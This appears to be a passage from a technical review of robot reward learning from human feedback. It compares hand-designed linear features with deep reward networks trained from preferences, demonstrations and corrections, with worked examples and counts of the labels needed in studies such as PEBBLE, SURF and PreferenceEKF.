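The drawback of batching is that later questions in a batch can't use the earlier answers. Suppose the learner starts with the (4, −4) pair. If the person chooses A, a good follow-up is a pair with a difference of (4, −10), which gives about 0.8 bits of information on average. If the person chooses B, the same follow-up gives less than 0.1 bits, and the learner should ask about (10, −4) instead. A learner that must pick both questions in advance can expect about 0.45 bits from the second one.

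Batches also tend to fill with near-copies, because questions that resemble the best one also score well. Checking every batch would avoid this, but there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from a shortlist of 200. Bıyık and Sadigh use a shortcut called successive elimination, which finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain. In 2024, Biyik and colleagues added a method based on determinantal point processes, which score a whole batch for informativeness and variety. For two questions with similarity s, the score includes the factor 1 − s², so a pair of copies scores zero. This method learned fastest in four of five simulated tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest in the other.

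Bıyık and Sadigh's guarantee allows for batches of ten to need ten times as many questions as asking one at a time, but only because it assumes that nine of every ten questions are worthless. The measured loss of efficiency was much smaller. In a simple system where every combination of features was reachable, asking one question at a time did best, as the theory predicts. In the tossing and lunar-landing tasks, asking one at a time did worse than batches, probably because the search for the best question got stuck.

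### Learning the same weights from demonstrations and pushes

Demonstrations change the weights through feature totals. Under the Boltzmann model, the step that makes a demonstration more probable is

new w = old w + α·[Φ(demonstrated) − average Φ that the model expects]

In the coffee task, with all weights at zero, the model assigns equal probability to routes A, B and C, so the expected totals are 5.67 for height, 1.5 for tilt and 1 for the laptop. A demonstration of A has totals of 6, 1 and 0. With α = 0.1, the weights move to 0.03, −0.05 and −0.1. The tilt and laptop weights move in the right direction, but the height weight moves the wrong way because A is higher than B.

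The weights stop changing once the model's expected feature totals match the demonstrated ones. If ten demonstrations include A seven times, B twice and C once, the totals match when the model predicts those same proportions. That fixes the tilt weight at −1.3 but not the height and laptop weights, because A and B differ in both height and laptop distance. A height weight of −1 with a laptop weight of −0.75 fits perfectly, and so does 0 with −0.42. The person would have to demonstrate in a different scene to determine both weights. With a single demonstration of A, the totals match only if the model gives A a probability of 1, which would take infinitely large weights. A prior or a limit on the length of the weight vector prevents this.

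Physical corrections lead to nearly the same rule. Bajcsy, O’Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, assume that someone who pushes the arm wants a path with a higher reward but also wants to avoid effort. They start from a bell-shaped prior centred on the robot's initial weights and look for the most probable weights after the push. After some approximations, this gives the update from the coffee example, which adds α times the change in feature totals. The effort term drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights. In this derivation α is the variance of the prior, so a designer who trusts the initial weights should make it small.

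The robot replans as soon as its weights change, so a push can improve the rest of the current motion. Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with ten people and a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. At first, the arm tilted the cup, lifted it too high or moved it over a laptop. They compared the learning robot with one that gave way to a push and then returned to its old path. People pushed the learning robot for less time and with less force, and its paths were better. On a seven-point scale for whether the robot understood the task, the learning robot scored 5.1 and the other scored 1.7, but people found the learning robot no easier to predict.

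This was an easy case because the robot had two features, speed and the one that needed correcting, and the researchers had told participants the goal. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that with more features, the robot would also have to infer which one a push was meant to correct.

A robot can use more than one of these forms of feedback. Palan and colleagues, for example, combine demonstrations with comparisons. The posterior after the demonstrations becomes the prior for the first comparison.

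### How many answers people have given

| Study | Task | Features | Teacher | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) | Driving | 4 | 10 people | 150 each, about 70 enough |
| Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) | Tossing | 4 | 10 people | 150 each, about 100 enough |
| Bıyık and colleagues (2019) | Driving, tossing | 4 | 15 people | 15 per method |
| Bıyık and colleagues (2019) | Reaching with a Fetch robot | 3 | 12 people | 15 per method |
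| Biyik and colleagues (2024) | Five simulated tasks | 3 to 6 | 100 simulated teachers per task, no mistakes | 60, or 90 with six features |

The figures of 70 and 100 answers are the most useful, because they come from people and refer to a result. They are rough, though, because Bıyık and Sadigh judged by eye when the driving had become safe and sensible. They also fixed the car's speed, so the learned reward only controlled steering. According to the bit count in the previous section, learning four weights takes at least 37 answers from someone who picks the better option 88% of the time. The learner here needed two to three times as many, which is respectable for batches it chose by volume removal, though the two targets aren't the same.

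The other rows show how many questions the researchers chose to ask. Fifteen answers were enough to show that one way of choosing questions beat another, but that doesn't mean they are enough to learn a good reward. The simulated teachers in the 2024 study never made a mistake, so reaching the same alignment with real people would probably take more than 60 questions. That paper also repeats the figures of 70 and 100 from the 2018 user study, so they aren't independent evidence.

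The method worked better for some people than for others. Eight of the ten drivers ended up with similar weights. Of the remaining two, one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and one considered some collisions to be near-misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. After 150 answers, their weights were still less certain than the others'. In the tossing task, some people couldn't decide how to rank a throw that landed between the two baskets, and their weights stayed uncertain too.

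### Asking which feature matters

Because a designer chose the features, the robot can ask about them by name. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison of two trajectories by asking which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. They assume people tend to name the feature whose weight, multiplied by its difference between the trajectories, is largest.

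In the worked example, suppose the person chooses A and says that the first feature was the reason. The probability of giving that reason is 0.88 for weights of (1, 0), 0.27 for (0, 1) and 0.67 for (0.71, 0.71). The answer changes the posteriors from 0.48, 0.15 and 0.37 to 0.60, 0.06 and 0.35. Here, it changes them as much as a second person with the same preferences choosing A would.

Basu and colleagues used seven driving features, including distance from the lane centre, speed and a preference for the right-hand lane. In simulations of up to 40 questions, the richer questions led to lower regret, whether the answers were perfect or included realistic mistakes. Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type. In new driving scenes, they chose the car trained with the richer questions 74% of the time.

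That comparison used the same number of questions for both methods, but each richer question requires two answers. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of the person's time. The result is still encouraging, because naming a feature probably takes less time than watching two more trajectories.

Asking the feature question may also make people's comparisons more accurate. In a small pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated a rationality coefficient of 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. When one trajectory is better by one point, a coefficient of 1.6 means that people choose it 83% of the time, and 5.65 means that they choose it more than 99% of the time. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of pairs, since the method with the feature question tends to pick trajectories that differ in only a few features.

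Letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature question also improved learning in simulation, but the benefit vanished when the learner accounted for that answer when choosing questions. In one test, the probability the learner gave to the true weights rose from 0.012 to 0.016 when simulated people could answer "I don't know", but fell to 0.003 when the learner also planned for that answer. This more accurate model of the person made learning worse, apparently because it interacted badly with volume removal.

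Feature questions only work if the person answering understands the features. "Distance to other cars" is easy to understand, but a feature that a network has learned may have no name.

### The designer's time

None of the papers in the table reports how long the designers spent on their features. A rough calculation suggests that designing them could easily take longer than giving the feedback. At ten seconds each, 100 answers take about 17 minutes, and a person could give 2,880 in an eight-hour day. A designer who needs one day to write and test four features therefore spends far more time than any single teacher in these studies.

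The designer only has to write the features once per task, though. The ten people in the 2018 driving study all used the same four features, so if writing them took an eight-hour day, that would be 48 minutes per person. With a thousand users it would be 29 seconds. Hand-specified features therefore suit a product that many people will adjust to their own taste much better than a robot that will do one job for one owner, unless somebody has already written the features for that job.

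Designers also contribute knowledge through other choices, which are sensible but make the learner's job easier without adding to the count of human answers. Basu and colleagues built their 7,000 possible questions from 19 reward functions, after rejecting implausible ones such as those that rewarded crashing. Bıyık and colleagues removed the speed feature from the Fetch task before testing it on people. Biyik and colleagues shortened their simulated tasks so that the one-at-a-time method could run.

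Features can also capture preferences that their names don't suggest. In the tossing task, the basket feature measures only the distance to the nearest basket, so it can't represent a preference between the two. The learner could still learn one because another feature measures how far the object travels, and one basket is further away. If the baskets were at equal distances on either side of the robot, the four features would not distinguish them.

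## Training a deep reward network on raw states

A deep reward network needs a more elaborate training procedure than a handful of weights does. Most current methods descend from the one that Christiano, Leike and colleagues described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). It starts with two untrained networks, one for the reward and one for the policy, and repeats five steps:

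1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, which look random at first.
2. The program cuts the trajectories into segments of one to two seconds and selects pairs to show.
3. A person watches each pair as video clips and picks the better one or calls it a tie. The program discards pairs that the person can't compare.
4. The program adjusts the reward network so that it predicts the person's answers better.
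5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more predicted reward, and the new behaviour supplies the next segments.

Step 4 uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the network's predicted rewards summed over each segment. The program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one answer is −ln(P), where P is the predicted probability of the person's choice. If the person picks A and the two segments have equal predicted totals, the loss is 0.69. If A's total is two points higher than B's, the loss is 0.13, and if it is two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

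To reduce the loss, the program pushes the predicted reward up for every state in A and down for every state in B, with equal weight on each state. Each segment has 25 states, and one answer doesn't show which of them the person cared about. The network can learn that only from other comparisons that contain similar states.

Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. When A is ten points better than B, this assumption raises the predicted chance of a wrong answer from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 20. That lowers the loss from a wrong answer from 10 to 3, so a single mistake distorts the reward much less.

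People have to keep answering questions while the policy trains. When the researchers collected all the answers at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

### The counterpart for demonstrations

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward network on demonstrations, using the Boltzmann model. Inverse reinforcement learning means working backwards from behaviour to the reward that explains it. Each update goes as follows:

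1. The network assigns a reward to every state.
2. A planner computes how a noisily rational person would act under those rewards.
3. The program calculates how often that person would visit each state.
4. It subtracts these expected visits from the visits in the demonstrations.
5. It passes the differences back through the network to change the weights.

In the coffee task, suppose that only route B crosses the point directly above the laptop. If the network assigns all three routes the same reward, the expected number of visits to that point is 1/3 per trip. If the person only demonstrates route A, the demonstrated number is 0. The difference is −1/3, so the update lowers the reward there. Rewards at nearby points usually fall too, because the network computes them with the same weights. If a weighted sum replaces the network, the same calculation gives the linear update from the previous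 section.

Steps 2 and 3 require a model of how actions change the state, and the program has to repeat both steps at every update. This is manageable for the 1,024 cells of the paper's grid worlds, but much harder for a robot arm with seven joints.

In one of these grid worlds, the reward depended on the distances to objects of two colours but could not be written as a weighted sum of those distances. The network learned it, but a Gaussian process, a flexible model that interpolates between examples, needed fewer demonstrations. In another, the reward depended on how many of nine neighbouring cells were blue. The network did better there, and the Gaussian process needed more demonstrations to cover the 512 possible patterns.

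Wulfmeier and colleagues then removed the features, so the network's input showed only which object, if any, was in each cell. The network needed more demonstrations, but its performance converged towards what it had achieved with the features. It couldn't have done better, because the researchers had computed the true reward from those same features. The demonstrations were synthetic, and 30% of their actions were random. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) later used this kind of training to learn to dock a boat from expert data.

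### Labels and hours in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and then on behaviours that had no existing reward function.

| Task | Teacher | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight robotics tasks | People | 700 | Close to training on the true reward |
| Eight robotics tasks | Scripted | 1,400 | Slightly better than training on the true reward |
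| BeamRider and Pong | Scripted | 3,300 | Equal or close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | People | 5,500 | Mixed, with no progress past the first level of Qbert |
| Hopper robot doing backflips | The researchers | 900 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
| Half-Cheetah robot moving on one leg | The researchers | 800 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | The researchers | About 1,300 | Learned for much of each episode |

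Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons took 35 to 58 minutes. The paper reports that labeling took between fifteen minutes and five hours, depending on the experiment. It estimates that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

The robotics figure of 700 is weak evidence of how much feedback it takes to learn features from scratch. The inputs were already quantities such as positions and velocities, and the true rewards were second-degree polynomials of them. The researchers say in a footnote that a simpler model would have been enough for these tasks. For a robot with 27 inputs, such a polynomial is a linear reward with 405 features, namely the inputs, their squares and their pairwise products.

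The Atari reward network took four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels as input, or 28,224 numbers, and had to learn to detect ships, balls and cars from them. Atari is therefore a better test of learning from raw states than the robotics tasks. The Atari experiments used nearly eight times as many human labels, with less consistent results. The games also differ from the robotics tasks in other ways, so the inputs may not account for the whole increase.

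### Fewer labels or less practice?

A deep learner needs a lot of practice by the robot as well as human feedback. The Atari agents trained for 50 million time steps, about 39 days of play at normal speed. A simulator ran those steps in about a day, but a physical robot could not. Later methods need less practice, less feedback, or both.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made two main changes to the loop. Before anyone answers a question, the robot spends 10,000 steps exploring, with a temporary reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

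temporary reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest state visited so far)

If the agent does a little extra practice before the first clips are recorded, they show varied movement instead of random twitching. The answers about those clips are then more informative, so fewer labels are needed.

The other change reduces how much the robot has to practise. Whenever the reward network changes, PEBBLE recalculates the reward of all the robot's stored experience and keeps learning from it, which the algorithms in the 2017 study couldn't do. This can also reduce the number of labels needed, because a policy that learns slowly keeps moving into unfamiliar behaviour for longer, and the person has to keep answering questions about it. In the Walker and Cheetah tasks, PEBBLE asked 140 questions every 20,000 steps and reached its limit of 1,400 after about 200,000 steps.

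With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 comparisons, did worse than its own equivalent trained on the true reward. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase improved the older method in two of the three tasks, so some of PEBBLE's advantage came from exploration.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two ways of getting more from each label, one of which is pseudo-labelling. The program takes pairs of segments that nobody has judged from stored experience. If the network gives at least a 99% probability that the person would prefer one segment, the program treats that prediction as the person's answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this requires a gap of at least 4.6 between the two segments' predicted total rewards. A lower threshold would add more pairs, but the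 network would also train on more wrong labels.

The second technique is cropping. SURF takes two segments of 60 steps, cuts a piece of the same length, between 45 and 55 steps, from each, and assumes that the person's preference still holds. One answer yields 1,441 different pairs of crops. The network learns far less from these than it would from 1,441 separate answers, but they make it less likely to rely on where a clip starts and ends. Neither technique requires the robot to practice more.

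| Method | Task | Teacher | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | Scripted | 400 to 1,400 |
| PEBBLE | Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | Scripted | 2,500 to 10,000 |
| PEBBLE | Sweep Into, Drawer Open | Scripted | 25,000 to 50,000 |
| PEBBLE | Hopper doing a backflip | The researchers | 50 |
| PEBBLE | Quadruped waving a front leg | The researchers | 200 |
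| SURF | Window Open | Scripted | 400 |
| SURF | Walker, from camera images | Scripted | 200 |

Park and colleagues say that PEBBLE needs about six times as many queries as SURF on Window Open, 2,500 against 400, but the two sets of queries contain similar amounts of behaviour. PEBBLE's segments were only 10 steps long, so its 2,500 pairs contain 50,000 steps, while SURF's 400 pairs contain 48,000. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips help more per clip but less per frame, and that beyond a certain length, the time people need grows roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. Using SURF might therefore save a person much less than five-sixths of their time. SURF still has an advantage, because PEBBLE remained far behind when Park and colleagues gave both methods 400 queries.

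The drop in backflip counts from 900 in 2017 to 50 for PEBBLE may also overstate the improvement, because in each case the researchers were teaching their own system, and there was no common standard for a good backflip.

Two methods from 2026 differ in where the robot's experience comes from. *UBP2* (2026) starts with no recorded experience and no reward model from other tasks. It learns a model of the environment during training and uses uncertainty to guide exploration. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) learns offline, from recorded behaviour. It needs fewer labels because it learns a representation of the behaviour without any reward.

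Offline learning has practical advantages for robots. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that online methods keep users in the training loop and can expose people or hardware to unsafe behaviour during early exploration. But with offline learning, people can't be asked to judge behaviour missing from the recordings, which makes problems like the endless Pong rallies harder to correct.

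One of the largest reported reductions in labels comes from work on language models rather than robots. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched a system trained offline on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. Their method updates the reward model and the language model as labels arrive, and it uses the reward model's uncertainty to guide exploration. They extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at a million labels.

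### Choosing questions for a network

The random walk that samples four weights for the information-gain score is usually too slow for 20,000 parameters. Most deep methods therefore train a small ensemble of networks with different random starting points or data, then collect feedback on the pairs for which the networks' predictions differ most.

Christiano and colleagues used three networks and called the method a crude approximation. If each network predicts just A or B, the three can only be unanimous or split two to one, which is little help in ranking thousands of possible questions. They may also all make the same wrong prediction about behaviour that none of them was trained on.

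Another common rule, entropy, selects the pairs whose answers are hardest for the model to predict. Like volume removal, it can waste questions on pairs that score equally under every plausible reward.

In the 2017 experiments, choosing questions by disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing them at random. For PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues found that choosing questions by disagreement and by entropy both helped with the four-legged Quadruped and generally with the harder manipulation tasks, but made little difference for Walker, Cheetah, Drawer Close and Window Open.

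### PreferenceEKF: tracking 200 numbers instead of thousands

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, make information gain practical for networks by restricting where the learner looks. Their method, PreferenceEKF, assumes that a good reward network lies close to a small subspace of the full parameter space:

θ = A·z + θ*

θ is the full list of network parameters, θ* is a fixed starting point, and z is a list of 200 numbers. The matrix A converts a change in z into a change in every parameter. Their standard network has two layers of 64 units, so with the 27 inputs of the coffee task it would have about 6,000 parameters. Recording how uncertain the learner is about each parameter, and how those uncertainties are related, would take a table of 36 million entries. For z, the table has 40,000.

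To find the subspace, the program trains the network for 420 steps on eight labelled comparisons. It keeps 200 snapshots of the parameters along the way and extracts the main directions in which they vary. It then starts with a bell-shaped belief about z and repeats four steps:

1. It draws 100 values of z from its current belief and turns each into a complete reward network.
2. It uses these networks to find the most informative question in a pool of 150,000.
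3. The teacher answers.
4. An extended Kalman filter updates the belief about z.

Engineers use Kalman filters to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is z and the measurement is the teacher's answer. The update is

new mean = old mean + K·(answer − predicted probability)

where the answer is 1 for A and 0 for B. The gain K is large when the learner is uncertain about z and small when the answer is noisy or barely depends on z.

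In an example with a single direction, the variance and the noise are both 0.07, as in the paper, and moving one unit along the direction widens the predicted gap between A and B by four points. If the network starts by giving A a 50% chance of being picked and the teacher picks A, the mean moves by 0.25, the prediction rises to 73% and the variance halves. If the network already gives A a 98% chance, the same answer moves the mean by less than 0.002. An answer of B would move it by only about 0.08 the other way, so one unexpected answer can't undo much of the earlier learning.

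Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour that includes simulated walking, a robot hand twirling a pen and maze navigation. Each run used 60 questions after the eight warm-up comparisons. The scripted teacher got roughly 5% to 15% of the labels wrong. They scored each reward by how well it predicted 3,000 held-out answers, and compared the method with four other ways of representing a network's uncertainty.

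PreferenceEKF learned faster than three of the other methods, including an ensemble of five networks. It did about as well as a random-walk method that samples only the network's last layer, but took an average of 12 minutes, compared with 780 for the random-walk method.

Choosing the questions contributed little to PreferenceEKF's success. It scored only 0.01 higher with chosen questions than with random ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Choosing questions raised the ensemble's score by 0.12. The reported averages imply that PreferenceEKF with random questions still beat the ensemble with chosen ones by about 0.04, so most of its advantage seems to come from how it represents and updates the reward.

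Sixty-eight answers provide at most 68 bits, about a third of a bit for each of the 200 numbers. The learner can't have determined most of them precisely, so it must depend heavily on its initial belief and on the choice of subspace. It is also sensitive to the noise settings. With some values it began to overfit after a few questions, and with others it hardly learned at all.

The methods that made better predictions didn't produce better policies. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards learned by each of the five methods, the policies performed about equally well, and matched or fell slightly short of policies trained on the true reward.

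The experiments also used recordings of real robot arms on three tasks, where the labels came from pairing a successful attempt with a failed one. PreferenceEKF and the last-layer method did best on these tasks. On three tasks with camera images, PreferenceEKF did about as well as the ensemble, but it needed 150 warm-up comparisons instead of eight and started from an image network already trained on other pictures.

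### Scripted teachers and real people

Most of the evidence comes from scripted teachers. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) attributes this to cost and notes that robotics papers tend to use people only for demonstrations of novel behaviour, such as lifting a leg. All of SURF's results and PEBBLE's benchmark scores come from scripted teachers. A person taking three to five seconds per answer would need 42 to 69 hours to get through PEBBLE's largest budget of 50,000 comparisons.

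*RIME* (2024) describes three common kinds of scripted teacher. An oracle always picks the segment with the higher true reward. An equal teacher does too, unless the difference in reward is below a threshold, in which case it declares a tie. The threshold is 2.5 points for 50-step segments, 1,000-step episodes and an average return of 500. A mistake teacher gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, however obvious the right one is. People are more likely to make mistakes when two segments are close in quality, and they also get tired, misread clips and disagree with one another.

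*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with several kinds of imperfect teacher, found that existing algorithms often performed poorly when some labels were wrong. A perfect teacher isn't ideal either, because noise-free answers don't directly show how much better one segment is than the other.

In the 2017 robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones. In the Atari games, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. Human labels did better than scripted ones in the Ant task, where the researchers had asked people to favour robots that stood upright. They also helped in Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which gave the agent something to learn from before it could overtake.

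These results from human feedback are limited because each curve is a single run and the contractors followed instructions rather than their own tastes. The researchers told them to judge the Hopper robot first by how far its centre moved to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. In effect, the researchers chose the features and passed them to the network through the contractors' answers.

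More recent comparisons also show a modest average loss with human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones across seven data sets. Nearly all the drop came from the two Walker data sets, and the score on one of them fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Four people with no robotics background provided the labels for the four manipulation tasks, and the scores on those tasks barely changed.

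When Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on crowd-sourced human labels, none of the five methods they compared predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They suspect that the crowd had conflicting preferences, which a single Gaussian belief can't represent. They didn't test PreferenceEKF on labels from one real person.

Studies with people can also measure feedback in minutes. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) timed each type of query, because a comparison takes longer to answer than the simpler labels used by an earlier method. After 20 minutes of feedback, the agents trained on comparisons still performed considerably better than those trained on the simpler labels, but they weren't clearly safer. After 40 minutes, only a method that collected justifications along with the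 preferences stood out on safety.

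## Comparing the two on the same robot and task

People gave about 70 answers to teach a simulated car a linear reward, while PEBBLE used up to 1,400 to train a deep-network reward for a simulated walking robot. The tasks, teachers and standards of success all differed, so the ratio of these numbers doesn't measure the difference between the reward models. A fair test gives both learners the same task, teachers, amount of human time and observations. It also uses the same method to turn a reward into motion and the same source for the true reward.

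Matching the number of inputs is not enough to match human time. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, found that mental load and perceived usability differ significantly between types of interaction, so six demonstrations and six comparisons do not take the same effort. Total human time also includes any teaching done before the count starts.

Both learners should also receive the same information. A network that receives only joint angles can't learn to avoid a moving laptop, however much feedback it gets. If it performs worse than a linear learner that receives the distance to the laptop, the result doesn't show that networks need more feedback.

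The comparison should also use the same planner for both rewards, because policy training sometimes fails or produces policies of very uneven quality, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out.

Researchers also need a measure that works for both learners, such as regret. Alignment doesn't work for a deep network, which has no feature weights to compare with the true ones. But regret can change from one scene to the next. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives a path-planning example in which two sets of learned weights both have an alignment of 0.98. In one scene, their regrets are 0.08 and 0.52. Moving the goal reverses the order, with regrets of 0.17 and 0. Across many random weights and scenes, the correlation between performance in one scene and performance in another averaged 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80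 for serving drinks. Researchers should therefore test both learners on some scenes that neither has trained on.

The source of the true reward is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that researchers usually assume it is a weighted sum of predefined features. A linear learner given those same features can represent the true reward exactly. Using real people doesn't necessarily remove this advantage. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing comparison questions, participants answered six questions per task. However, the researchers chose the task instructions to define a true reward linear in their features.

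### How one demonstration becomes many comparisons

Mehta and Losey compared their deep network with feature-based learners in three tests on robot arms, with simulated people as teachers. The learners received between six and 20 inputs, which would be very few for a network if each input were a single training example.

Their program gets more out of a demonstration by bending it. It generates many slightly different paths and trains the network to score the person's path above each of them, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

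alternative path = demonstrated path + M·λ

Here λ is a list of random numbers, one for each time step, and M is a matrix that spreads each number over the neighbouring steps. On a path with three points, a random number of 1 at the middle point moves the points by 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4, so the path bends smoothly instead of jumping at one point. If the alternatives were jagged, the network could tell the two paths apart by their roughness and learn little about the task.

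The corrected piece of a path should score higher than both the piece it replaced and bent versions of itself, so a correction produces two kinds of comparison. When a person picks path A over path B, the program adds no further comparisons, because A may still be worse than other paths close to it.

The extra comparisons contain no new answers from the person. They encode the assumption that the person's path is better than any nearby path, so that a network can train on it. In the coffee task, bending a demonstration of route A would produce paths that run a little closer to the laptop or a little higher above the table. If the bends are small, none of these paths passes over the laptop, so the network has to extrapolate to judge route B.

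The assumption can also turn one mistake into many wrong training comparisons. Mehta and Losey describe a teacher who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal. The program would then train the network to prefer stopping short over each bent alternative. They suggest comparisons could help, because someone who can't reach across the table can still recognise a robot that does.

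The reward model is an average of three small networks, which the program retrains after every input. An optimiser then searches directly for the path with the highest reward. This avoids the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which can be slow and unsafe with a person standing next to the arm.

### Six inputs

In the first test, 15 simulated people taught a seven-jointed arm to carry a cup of coffee. The two tasks were to keep the cup close to the table and to avoid passing over a laptop. The network and RRIC, a Bayesian learner based on the reward-rational choice framework of Jeon and colleagues, each received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. RRIC also had every relevant feature, so it only needed to learn the weights.

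The difference in regret between the network and RRIC was not significant (p = 0.548), and Mehta and Losey count this as support for their hypothesis that the two would match. If the learners were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 55% of the time. The result doesn't show that they are equal, though, because a small test often misses real differences. With 15 simulated people, a standard paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. It would miss a difference of half a standard deviation more often than not.

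A p-value of 0.548 can't establish that two learners are equivalent. To show that, a researcher would first have to choose the largest gap in regret that users could tolerate, then find that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that gap.

The result also depended on the mix of inputs. The same network did significantly worse when all six inputs were of one type, or when it received only two of the three types. Versions that learned from corrections alone, or from demonstrations and corrections, did better than the other restricted versions. Mehta and Losey attribute this to the robot updating its reward after each correction, which lets the next correction address whatever is still wrong. RRIC always received all three types, so the test doesn't show how the two would compare after six demonstrations.

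Mehta and Losey then tried the network with 15 real people, five for each of three tasks. Each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. Teaching and learning took about ten minutes in total. In all three tasks, their method had lower regret than two others that learn without features, one based on adversarial training and one developed for Atari games. It was clearly better than a third method, which copies the person's actions, only when the task was to keep away from the user. The first two methods train policies by reinforcement learning, so the planner may explain part of the difference. More importantly, the study did not include a feature-based learner. It shows that people can teach a network a simple arm movement with six pieces of feedback, but not that they would have needed fewer with designed features.

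### Twenty inputs, with and without the features

The second test varied what the designer had told the robot. Ten simulated people taught a six-jointed arm to reach a goal while staying close to the table (Table), avoiding the space above a laptop (Laptop) or keeping a cup upright (Cup). Each task depended on two features, the distance to the goal and one for how the arm got there, such as the cup's orientation.

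The comparison included the network and two feature-based methods. Coactive assumes its features are complete and learns their weights. FERL, the method of Bobu and colleagues, first learns any missing feature from separate demonstrations of that feature, then learns the weights as Coactive does. The network received the raw state and any features the other two methods started with. All three methods then received one demonstration of the task and 19 corrections.

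| Features known | Table | Laptop | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No significant difference from either | No significant difference from Coactive, worse than FERL | Worse than both |
| Distance to goal only | No significant difference from Coactive, better than FERL | Better than both | Better than both |
| None | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

*How the network's regret compared with that of Coactive and FERL after 20 inputs.*

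Missing information can't explain why the network did worse on Cup, because it had both features as well as the raw state. It still had to learn that the features were what mattered, which Mehta and Losey say is why it starts from worse performance. Twenty inputs weren't enough for it to catch up on Cup, even with the synthetic comparisons.

Some of the other results look unreliable. When both features are known, FERL has no feature to add and builds its reward the same way as Coactive. Yet on Laptop the network was significantly worse than FERL but not Coactive (p = 0.117). Random variation between the ten simulated people, or some detail of the implementation, could easily explain the difference.

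FERL also received ten feature demonstrations for each missing feature, which Mehta and Losey did not count in the 20 inputs. Its total was therefore 30 inputs with one missing feature and 40 with two. Counting the extra demonstrations would make the network's advantage larger, but the size of that advantage in human time is unclear because a feature demonstration may be quicker to give than a demonstration of the whole task. The description of the results also refers to FERL learning the missing feature from "the first four interactions", which does not match the description of the procedure.

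The comparison with Coactive in the bottom row is close to meaningless because, without features, Coactive has no weights to learn. The middle row is a fairer test of an incomplete feature list, but a severe one, since the robot could represent where to go but not how to get there. Omitting only one feature in ten might hurt performance much less.

### Ten comparisons and one feature too few

For the third test, Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people, each with different random weights on three features: the distance to a bowl, the height above the table and the distance to a ball. Each person gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparison questions. Mehta and Losey compared their method with DemPref, a feature-based method by Palan and colleagues that also combines demonstrations and comparisons. Both methods chose their questions from the same set of 1,000 trajectories.

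With all three features, DemPref ended with significantly lower regret than the network, as the bit count would suggest. DemPref only had to find three weights, and the true reward was an exact weighted sum of its features. The network never received the features in this test, so its higher regret, unlike on Cup, combines the effects of a more flexible model and less helpful inputs.

Mehta and Losey then removed one feature at a time from DemPref and averaged the three sets of results. DemPref's regret now rose as people answered more comparison questions, because it fit each answer to the two remaining features. By the end, the network's regret was significantly lower than DemPref's.

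With 500 simulated people, the test can detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation, so "significantly lower" could describe a tiny gap. The first test, by contrast, could miss a large one. The direction of DemPref's curve doesn't depend on how sensitive the tests are, and it is the stronger evidence that more answers can't replace the missing feature.

The network also did better with questions chosen because its three component networks disagreed on them most informatively than with random questions, and both kinds improved on the demonstration alone. Comparing a linear learner given actively chosen questions with a network given random ones would therefore exaggerate the benefit of hand-specified features.

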